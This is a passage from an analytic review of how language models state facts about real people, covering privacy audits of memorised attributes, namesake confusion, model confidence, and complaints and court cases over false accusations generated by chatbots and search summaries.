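*s*(Ann, *v*) = [*L*(this person, *v*) − *L*(Ann, *v*)] − average of [*L*(this person, *v*) − *L*(similar name, *v*)]

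The average covers scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe. The term for "this person" appears in both brackets with the same weight, so it cancels:

*s*(Ann, *v*) = average of *L*(similar name, *v*) − *L*(Ann, *v*)

A value therefore scores highly if the model gives it a much higher probability for Ann than for people with scrambled versions of her name. This comparison removes some name cues but not all. "Enaj Doe" keeps Jane Doe's surname but no longer sounds like a woman's name in English, so a guess about Jane's sex based on her first name could still score well.

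Staufer tested 15 open models on the occupation, language, birthplace, sex and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata, half of them well known. The test included no family ties. Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true value first in 38.8% of the wordings for well-known people and 22.4% for the others. When success in any one of 11 wordings was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. Estimates of how many of these facts the model has stored therefore depend heavily on how consistent its answers have to be.

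### Fifty attributes of famous people

Commercial models generally don't score sentences that a user supplies, so WikiMem doesn't work on them directly. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted it by giving the model the first two characters of the true answer. For example, the model is asked to complete "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and the right answer is "Hogwarts". They repeated this in up to five wordings and with 20 random two-letter openings, then ranked the completions, mainly by how often each came up. Precision is the share of the selected completions that match a true value.

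They tested 100 famous people on five commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A) and three small open ones (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B):

| Attribute | Precision, five commercial models | Precision, three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.91–0.94 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Spouse | 0.75–0.85 | 0.22–0.42 |
| Father | 0.43–0.81 | 0.12–0.58 |
| Mother | 0.28–0.71 | 0.02–0.36 |
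| Sibling | 0.32–0.58 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Child | 0.30–0.53 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Employer | 0.32–0.45 | 0.06–0.26 |
| Stepparent | 0.08–0.33 | 0.00–0.06 |

Staufer and Morehouse conclude that models often get basic demographic facts right but are unreliable on family ties. The conclusion about family ties is too negative about the commercial models' answers on spouses, which were more precise than their answers on employers. Precision on mothers' names ranged from 0.71 for Grok-3 to 0.02 for Ministral 8B.

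#### How much two letters give away

The two-letter hint makes these figures hard to compare with those from ordinary questions. If a mother's name begins with "Ma", the likely first names are Mary, Margaret, Maria and a few others. The matching rules also accept a first name alone, or any completion that a separate program rates as close enough in meaning. A model that guesses well could therefore score well on mothers without having stored any of their names.

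Some results suggest that hints and loose matching inflated precision. Grok-3 scored 0.91 on phone numbers, but it surely hasn't stored the phone numbers of about 90 celebrities. Ministral 8B scored 0.84 on both dates of birth and dates of baptism, though few biographies mention a date of baptism. For dates of birth, the test supplied the first two digits and could accept a date that was merely similar. The chance of guessing a full date, less than 1 in 35,000, therefore doesn't apply, though Staufer and Morehouse use it to argue that models must have stored dates of birth.

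The researchers subtracted what each model predicts for "this person", which should remove some of the benefit of the hint, but they didn't keep WikiMem's correction for similar names. The 100 invented people in the study can't make up for this, because an invented person has no true mother and so no true first letters to reveal. The researchers could compare the models' confidence about famous and invented people, but not their precision.

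However, the hint can't fully explain Grok-3's lead, because all eight models received the same two letters and two of the small ones still scored only 0.02 and 0.11 on mothers. Grok-3 may be better at using hints, but it probably leads mostly because it stored more of the names.

### What GPT-4o produces about ordinary people

In the second part of the study, 303 residents of the EU tested what GPT-4o said about them. Each chose three of the 50 attributes and entered the true values. The researchers' software sent GPT-4o the participant's name and the first two characters of each value, and the participants judged the results. GPT-4o's first guess was right 45% of the time overall.

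| Attribute | First guess right |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% |
| Native language | 77% |
| Eye colour | 72% |
| Hair colour | 72% |
| Place of birth | 38% |
| Name of mother, father, sibling, spouse or child | 8% (3 of 40) |
| Occupation | 7% |
| Date of birth | 4% |

Staufer and Morehouse report that GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 attributes, but this is less personal information than the number suggests. One attribute is the number of people the participant had killed, where GPT-4o was right for 7 of 8 people, presumably by answering zero. Another is awards received, where it was right for 2 of 3. Most of the others have only a few common values or follow fairly easily from a name.

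The researchers doubt that GPT-4o was just giving the most common answer, because it also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes. But the hint could explain this. If a participant entered "blue", GPT-4o received "bl", and few eye colours begin that way. The hint doesn't always produce a correct answer, since GPT-4o was right about handedness for only 1 of 17 people, even though few possible answers begin with "ri". Still, a test that reveals the start of the answer can't show that a model has stored somebody's eye colour.

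Three other results suggest that GPT-4o was mostly inferring:

- It was right 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it didn't.
- A rare name should make it easier to find stored facts about one person, but GPT-4o did no better on rare names (46%) than on common ones (50%).
- Participants said that 25 of 30 occupations were available online, and GPT-4o got only 2 of the 30 right.

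Details that participants had seen or posted online were right 61% of the time, compared with 32% for other details. Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that inference doesn't explain all the correct answers. However, sex and native language were among the details most often online and are also among the easiest to guess, so the comparison doesn't separate memorisation from inference. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues accept in a later paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026), that the output alone can't show whether a model memorised a correct answer, inferred it or relied on what is common in the population.

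The family results are more informative because they are so poor. Even when given the first two letters, GPT-4o named the right relative in only 3 of 40 cases, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. For famous people, its precision was 0.62 on mothers and 0.75 on spouses. The sample is small, and participants chose which relatives to test, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

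A model with web search might have found many of the occupations. Neither this audit nor NameRank compared closed-book answers with answers that used search, so they can't show how much search would help. Search could also introduce errors, because the results for a name may be about someone else who shares it.

### People who share a name

When two people have the same name, a model may answer about the wrong one or combine facts about both. Suppose one Ann Smith is a chemist in Leeds and another is a novelist married to Paul. A model might describe a chemist who is married to Paul. Each claim is true of one Ann Smith, so a reader who checks them separately may find support for both.

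Neither audit measured how often models describe a namesake instead of the person asked about. In NameRank, a biography of the wrong person scores 0, the same as "unknown". Li and Shi report about 128,000 answers in which the model didn't decline, and about a third of these earned no credit. That third includes answers about namesakes, but also inventions and vague statements that only repeat the question. Some of the most convincing failures were wholly fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names. These are hard to spot because an invented biography of a computer scientist reads much like a real one. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the reference profile, answers that earned credit averaged 0.88 and those that didn't averaged 0.80.

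Indirect evidence suggests that sharing a name makes a person harder to recognise. According to Li and Shi, the earlier study *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that common East Asian surnames roughly halved the recognition of researchers. Writing Chinese names in the Roman alphabet makes this worse because many different names are then spelled the same way, so the questions about the informatics medallists also gave their names in Chinese characters. The EU study found no such effect for common names, but most of what GPT-4o got right there could be guessed without identifying the person.

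The clearest recent evidence that models merge people who share a name is Wang and Song's finding, described earlier, that GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave a public figure's occupation to an ordinary person with the same name. Adding a detail such as "from Stuttgart" to the question helps identify the right person, but Staufer and colleagues warn that added context can also steer a model towards stereotypes. The model may then base its answer on what is typical of people from Stuttgart rather than on anything it has stored about this person. An audit could measure merging directly by asking about both namesakes, each with an identifying detail, and counting how often facts about one appear in answers about the other.

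### Whether confidence helps

If models were confident only when they were right, users could ignore the other answers. The two audits measured confidence in different ways. Staufer and Morehouse calculated it from how strongly a model's completions converged on one value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence by this measure was generally higher for famous people than for invented ones, but it was a poor guide to which attributes a model got right. GPT-4o's averages for famous people show the problem:

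| Attribute | Confidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mother | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Stepparent | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Net worth | 0.85 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o was as confident about stepparents as about mothers, but far less accurate. Ministral 8B showed almost no confidence about invented people, but its average confidence about famous people's mothers was 0.48, with a precision of 0.02. It could apparently recognise famous people without being able to name their mothers. These results are averages for whole attributes, so confidence may still help show which answers about the same relation are more likely to be correct.

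Li and Shi instead showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3,350 pairs of names and asked which of the two the model knew more about, or whether it knew both equally well or neither. When a pair combined an invented name with one that the model knew, the models chose the invented name or called it a tie in only one of 684 comparisons. The models Wang and Song tested claimed to recognise invented names much more often, possibly because Li and Shi screened their invented names more thoroughly.

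The models were less reliable about real names. When they had shown knowledge of only one of the two names, they chose the right one 63% to 74% of the time and the wrong one 9% to 14% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they declined to choose.

Li and Shi conclude that the models' rankings reflect how famous a name is rather than what each model knows. The three models' rankings agreed closely with one another, with correlations of about 0.9, but hardly at all with how well each model had described the people it knew. The lack of agreement with description quality is weak evidence, because the measure of quality depended on which facts the reference profile happened to include. Li and Shi say that this measure can't be used to compare how much a model knows about different people.

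However, another of their results suggests that models have some access to whether they know a person, at least when the alternative is knowing nothing. In some pairs, the name that a model didn't know was the more widely recognised of the two. If models reported only fame, they should usually have chosen that name, but they did so in at most 9% of cases and declined to choose in 35% to 64%. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model. The question was about whole people, though, not about particular relations such as who someone's mother is.

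## Complaints and court cases over false statements

A complaint or lawsuit concerns one person, usually someone whose name a system has linked to a crime, whereas audits score thousands of answers in the same way. The documents record both the system's output and the truth, so we can ask what kind of error it made. The disputed accusations of crime were false. Nobody has published an examination of the models involved, so any account of how an error arose is inferred from the output.

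### Eight kinds of error

In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme sort false statements about people into eight kinds. They searched three databases of AI incidents and a list of data protection complaints. Because they found few cases, they also drew on errors known from other research, and some of their examples are hypothetical.

| Kind | False statement | Truth |
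|---|---|---|
| Fact | Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a convicted criminal | He has no connection with any crime |
| Role | Brian Hood was an offender in a bribery scandal | He was the whistleblower |
| Relation | Celina Euchner is married to the rapper Kontra K | She interviewed him |
| Identity | One Senator Grundy served in both the 1830s and 1930 | These were two men, Felix and Joseph Grundy |
| Time | Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | She resigned in 2023 |
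| Location | Barack Obama was born in Kenya | He was born in Hawaii |
| Context | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from one of his songs |
| Inference | Alice is a mother, because she is a woman | She has no children |

The false marriage is the same error as saying that the invented newsreader Nora Vale is married to her co-presenter. Magnussen and Böhme use "relation" only when both parties exist and have some real connection, so they would class a claim about a wife who doesn't exist as an error of fact.

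### Invented stories with true details

Holmen is a Norwegian who has never been in public life. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which he had killed two of his sons. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed with Norway's data protection authority. But the story gave his real home town, Trondheim, and the right number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to a real one. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives for a case that ChatGPT might have confused with his and found none.

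ChatGPT apparently answered from its weights alone, since the complaint mentions web search only as a feature of a later model. It could have guessed the true details. Holmen's name suggests Norway, and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Suppose a guesser would name the right town for 5% of Norwegian men and the right number of sons for 5% of them. It would get both right for about one man in 400. Because a match is that unlikely for any one person, it is some evidence that the model had stored something about Holmen's family. The evidence is weak, though, because ChatGPT answers questions about many people, and those who see a close match may be more likely to complain.

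The US senator Marsha Blackburn reported a similar mixture from Gemma, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. According to her letter to Google's chief executive (Blackburn, 2025), Gemma was asked whether anyone had accused her of a serious sexual crime. Nobody had, but Gemma supplied an accuser, a setting and links to news articles that don't exist. It set the story during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, but she ran for that office in 1998.

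The question already contained the accusation. Questions about Nietzsche meeting James Watt similarly led other models to describe the meeting. The dead links suggest that Gemma wasn't using search. Its answer looks invented apart from a few correct facts about her career.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI tools. Judge Adams (2026) notes in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Google does not contend that any of them are true. The outputs included accusations of various crimes, and two mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. The ex-wife looks like a product of recombination, because stories about such accusations often involve one. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented their sources. Adams doesn't say whether the tools searched the web.

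### Real connections with the wrong meaning

According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the American radio host Mark Walters was one of the media spokesmen for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Magnussen and Böhme add that the foundation had given him an award. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that involved the foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link to the document, as ABA Journal reports, and produced a summary only after further requests.

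The summary falsely stated that Walters was the foundation's treasurer and that he faced a claim for embezzlement. Magnussen and Böhme class the first error as a wrong relation. The second is an error of fact by their definitions, because there was no case against him. ChatGPT did not have the document, so it could use only Riehl's questions and its weights. Somebody with a known tie to the foundation was a plausible person to name.

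Martin Bernklau's case is a clearer example of a reversed role. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot presented Bernklau, a German journalist who reports on trials, as the offender in cases he had covered. Magnussen and Böhme report that the output also contained his phone number and home address. His name appears with these crimes because he wrote about them, so a system that relied on which words occur together would make this mistake. Copilot uses a search engine, so the confusion may have arisen while it processed retrieved articles rather than in training.

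### Errors made with search

Search clearly played a part in two cases about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One concerns James Keene, who pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and then helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), overviews in 2025 falsely stated that Keene was serving a life sentence, and each cited a Wikipedia page that did not say so. Any full account of Keene's work for the FBI has to mention Hall, so the system may have attributed facts about Hall to Keene.

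Keene alleges that Google apologised but did not fix the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he said in a complaint filed on 14 October 2026 that an overview had repeated the claim about a life sentence in June. Another overview, in September, correctly said that his sentence was ten years but added a weapons offence that he says he was never charged with. Google had not answered the new complaint by mid-October.

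The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac appears to have been merged with a namesake, an error that audits have so far barely measured. An overview falsely described him as a sex offender. SeekYourSounds' *Alleged defamation* reports that he has said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If he is right, the articles could have been accurate and the system attached them to the wrong person. MacDonald's *Alleged defamation* reports that a First Nation cancelled a concert it had booked with him because of the overview and later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 but ended the case on 29 July. The notice gives no reasons (105.9 The Region, 2026), so the withdrawal doesn't show who was right.

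### The duty of accuracy

European law treats a false statement about a person as a fault in how an organisation handles personal data, even if nobody believes the statement. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can also ask organisations to correct or erase data about them.

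noyb argues that ChatGPT's story about Holmen broke this duty. It has asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him, and it has suggested a fine. Confirmed breaches can cost up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* notes.

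OpenAI warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply, and says that a small warning does not remedy a false statement. Calling the warning an admission goes too far, because the article requires only reasonable steps. Regulators have not yet decided in Holmen's case what is reasonable for a language model. Ireland's data protection authority has led the case since June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

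### Correcting one claim in a model

If a language model names the wrong woman as Ann's mother, there is no single entry to correct, as there would be in a database. The model may have learned the error from many pages, or it may generate a name without having stored anything about her mother. In the second case there is no false fact to delete, and if the model stops giving one wrong name, it may give another.

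Fine-tuning a model on the correct answer can damage other stored facts, and the correction may not carry over to reverse or two-hop questions. This helps explain OpenAI's position in an earlier complaint by noyb about a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

Developers can also try machine unlearning, a group of methods for removing the effect of training data or suppressing particular outputs. Magnussen and Böhme consider these methods fairly suitable for false facts, wrong places and outdated information, but less so for wrong roles, relations and identities. For example, Bernklau's name is correctly associated with the trials he covered. Removing that association would also remove a true fact about his work, and unlearning wouldn't supply his correct role.

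#### What a name filter changes

Microsoft responded to Bernklau's complaint by blocking Copilot from using his name. The block stops users from getting the false accusations by asking about him by name, but it also stops them from finding his journalism through Copilot. Magnussen and Böhme say this could harm his reputation and income. A filter that recognises only a name would also block answers about everyone else with that name.

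The filter works on the output and doesn't change the weights, so a question that describes the person without using the name might still produce the same error. Filters also protect people only in the products that use them, which matters for models like Gemma. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, and said that people had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers. Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that Google kept the model available to developers. In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already copied the weights into hundreds of applications.

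She also wrote that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that the harm is avoidable. Gemini's response shows that one Google system could handle the question, but not that Google could have made the smaller Gemma equally safe. It also doesn't show whether Gemini succeeded through better recall, search or a rule about accusations.

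#### Search as a repair

ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, a change noyb attributes to ChatGPT's access to the web. Search can give the model accurate text, but its weights may not have improved, so the error could return when search is off or finds nothing. Keene's and MacIsaac's cases show that answers based on search can be wrong even when the pages are accurate.

Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising false statements about people more heavily in training, or teaching models to decline questions about people who aren't famous. The second measure would probably have protected Holmen, but it would not have helped Blackburn. It would also withhold correct answers about obscure people.

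### Warnings to users in American courts

A company can win an American defamation case even if its model's statement was false, because the claim also depends on whether a reader would take the statement as fact and whether the publisher was at fault. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

OpenAI won Walters's case on 19 May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that the judge found no defamatory meaning, because a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and a ChatGPT reply that it could not open the document. He found out within about 90 minutes that the claim was false, and he never published it. The judge also found that Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice.

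Google relied on this ruling in 2026, but two judges declined to apply it at the start of a case. On 14 September a federal judge in Illinois allowed Keene's claims about the life sentence to proceed. He reasoned that someone who searches for a name on Google wants facts, and that a link to a correct source doesn't necessarily make up for a false summary. Google says its overviews carry a warning, but Keene disputes that the warning always appeared.

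On 24 July, Starbuck's case also survived Google's motion to dismiss. Google argues that he deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and has named nobody who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Adams did not decide whether that is true or whether Google did anything wrong. At this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations if they were possible.

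One of those allegations rests on a chatbot's output. Starbuck says Google's AI produced an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams let the claim stand for now, but the output is very weak evidence. A model's weights don't record how many people have used it, so unless the tool had access to Google's records, it probably made up the number.

### Why the cases can't give an error rate

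These cases prove that systems can make damaging false statements about both private individuals and public figures, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the correct answers, the refusals or the errors that people never noticed. Magnussen and Böhme found very few documented cases, many of which had led to a complaint, and believe that many more go unreported. Error rates measured on finished models don't show how often users receive such statements either, because they come from prepared samples that don't reflect what users ask.

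The cases are also a skewed sample of errors, because someone falsely described as a convicted criminal has a reason to see a lawyer, while someone linked to the wrong mother or co-author rarely does. Blackburn and Starbuck both allege that Google's models are biased against conservatives, but their experiences can't establish that. A fair test would involve asking the models the same questions about similarly famous politicians from different parties and comparing how often they invented an accusation.
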